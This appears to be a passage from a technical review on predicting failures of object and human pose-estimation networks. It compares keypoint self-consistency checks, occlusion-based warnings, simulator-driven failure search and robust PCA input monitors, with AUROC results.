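*Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (Chan, 2026) checks whether the parts of the output are consistent with each other, instead of scoring the input. It covers rigid objects such as a can, a drill or a toy duck. A network locates fixed points on the object, called keypoints, and a solver finds the position and orientation that best fit them.

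The network locates each keypoint separately, so its predictions may not fit the object's known shape. Chan's method projects the object's true keypoints back into the image using the estimated pose and measures how far they land from the predicted ones. If one prediction is badly off, no rigid pose fits all the keypoints well, and some of these distances will be large. These distances are also residuals, but they come from the network's output instead of its input. The method also uses the distances between pairs of predicted keypoints and the network's confidence in each keypoint. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines these measurements into a probability of failure.

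The test used 1,214 images of eight partly hidden objects. In one version, a pose counted as a failure if its orientation was wrong by more than 5°, and 51% of the poses failed. The other version used a threshold of 10°, and 20% failed. In each of five runs, Chan trained the classifier on a fifth of the images and tested it on the rest.

| Score | AUROC, errors over 5° | AUROC, errors over 10° |
|---|---|---|
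| Confidence in the least certain keypoint | 0.663 | 0.796 |
| Conformal keypoint regions | 0.712 | 0.819 |
| Classifier using all confidences | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Classifier using reprojection distances | 0.785 | 0.888 |
| Classifier using both, plus pairwise distances | 0.830 | 0.905 |

The conformal method draws a circle around each keypoint that should contain the true position with a chosen probability. It then samples 50 possible poses from those circles, and a classifier uses the spread of the poses to predict failure. The conformal method took about 2 seconds per image, including the pose estimate, while Chan's method took 0.37 seconds and plain confidence took 0.33 seconds.

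The consistency method predicted failures clearly better than the confidence score of the least certain keypoint, but about four fifths of the improvement came from training a classifier on all the confidence scores. Geometry added 0.032 at 5° and 0.020 at 10°. One very uncertain keypoint is a poor sign of failure because the solver can often recover the pose from the others. A classifier can learn which keypoints matter and how to combine their scores.

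A robust PCA residual would therefore have to improve a classifier that already uses all the joint scores before we could say it adds anything. Beating the lowest joint score would not be enough. Chan did not include any monitor of the input image, so the study doesn't show whether a residual could improve such a classifier.

The approach also depends on rigid objects of known shape. Human joints bend, so the distance between a driver's wrist and shoulder can change even when the network makes no error. Limb lengths and joint ranges still limit which poses are possible, but they rule out fewer wrong poses than a rigid shape does. Chan's method could therefore perform much worse on people.

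### Hidden objects as a test of the four cases

Chan also reports how often the pose estimate failed when different amounts of the object were hidden, so we can check how well this one property of the input predicts failure.

| Share of object hidden | Number of cases | Errors over 5° | Errors over 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 5,478 | 42% | 9% |
| 20–40% | 1,658 | 43% | 13% |
| 40–60% | 1,017 | 70% | 32% |
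| 60–80% | 620 | 87% | 63% |
| 80% or more | 419 | 98% | 91% |

In 11% of the cases, at least 60% of the object is hidden. An alarm that flagged exactly those cases would catch about 43% of the errors over 10°, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. It would catch only about 20% of the errors over 5°, because roughly half of those errors occur when less than a fifth of the object is hidden.

Ranking all the cases by these five levels would give an AUROC of about 0.64 for errors over 5° and 0.77 for errors over 10°. Confidence in the least certain keypoint scored only slightly higher, at 0.663 and 0.796, but those figures are averages over the eight objects, so they are not directly comparable. An input property can therefore be a useful warning, especially of large errors.

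The calculation uses the true amount of occlusion, which a working monitor would have to estimate. Occlusion also causes failure unusually directly, and a robust PCA residual would mix it with shadows, clothing and everything else that departs from the shared patterns.

### Which unusual features matter to a pose network

Knowing what causes pose errors would help predict which large residuals are false alarms. In *PoseExaminer*, Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023) searched for such causes in networks that estimate a person's 3D pose and shape. They used a simulator that renders people in controllable poses, body shapes, clothes and surroundings.

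In the first phase of the search, many software agents look for poses that produce large errors. They are penalized for being close together so that they explore different kinds of failure, and a model of plausible human poses keeps them away from impossible ones. The second phase starts from a failed pose and widens the range of each joint's angle for as long as every sampled pose still fails, which gives a region of failures.

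Liu and colleagues found large regions of realistic poses that four leading networks got wrong. The networks also performed worse on very thin and very heavy bodies. In preliminary tests, common backgrounds and clothing were not key factors in the errors. If that also holds for driver images, a large residual from a bright sleeve is probably a false alarm, but one from a twisted arm is worth checking.

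Some of the poses the networks got wrong are common in real life, so they could recur throughout a driver's video and leave only a small residual. The search also looks only for failures, so it doesn't measure how often networks handle unusual poses correctly, which is needed to calculate a false-alarm rate.

A simulator could remove the need to mark joints by hand when testing robust PCA. It could place a moving figure in front of a fixed car interior and record the exact position of every joint. Liu and colleagues report that the failures they found carried over to real images, and that training on those failures improved results on two real collections. A simulated test would still need a smaller check on real drivers, because artificial lighting and clothes could produce different residuals.

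### Input monitors and output checks

The main argument for monitoring the input is that it needs no examples of failure. A set of normal images is enough to fit the subspace, and the monitor can then be used with any pose network or detector. An output check usually has to learn what errors look like from labelled examples. KGFP used tens of thousands of labelled photographs, but Chan's classifier trained on about 240, and halving that number reduced its performance only moderately. Labelling enough images for a single camera position may therefore take little work.

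A stronger argument is that a pixel residual does not depend on the network's answer, so it can be large even when the network is confidently wrong. The results on farther images support this, since ViM was much better than plain confidence there. The results on ordinary COCO photographs count against it, because for most of the missed people there was nothing unusual for a residual to measure.

Consistency checks can miss errors in a similar way. If the predicted keypoints all fit the same wrong pose, the reprojection distances are zero and only the confidence scores can reveal the error. The 2016 group's rule about left and right hands also misses the error when both labels are wrong. The input residual might still be large in such cases if the pose itself is unusual.

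Checks that work box by box have nothing to score when a detector draws no boxes, while a residual for the whole image still gives a number. KGFP also avoids the problem, because it uses the detector's internal features, which exist even if the detector reports no objects. Neither of the detector studies compares the two approaches on images without boxes, so they don't show which handles them better.

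The two kinds of warning can also be combined. Zimmermann and colleagues describe an earlier method that predicts the size of a network's error from several measures, including the network's confidence and the image's distance from familiar images. A model like this could also use a robust PCA residual, but it would need labelled errors, so the residual would lose its main advantage of not requiring labels. Anyone who has labelled enough frames to test the residual could also train an output check, and the residual is then worth computing only if it catches failures that the check misses.
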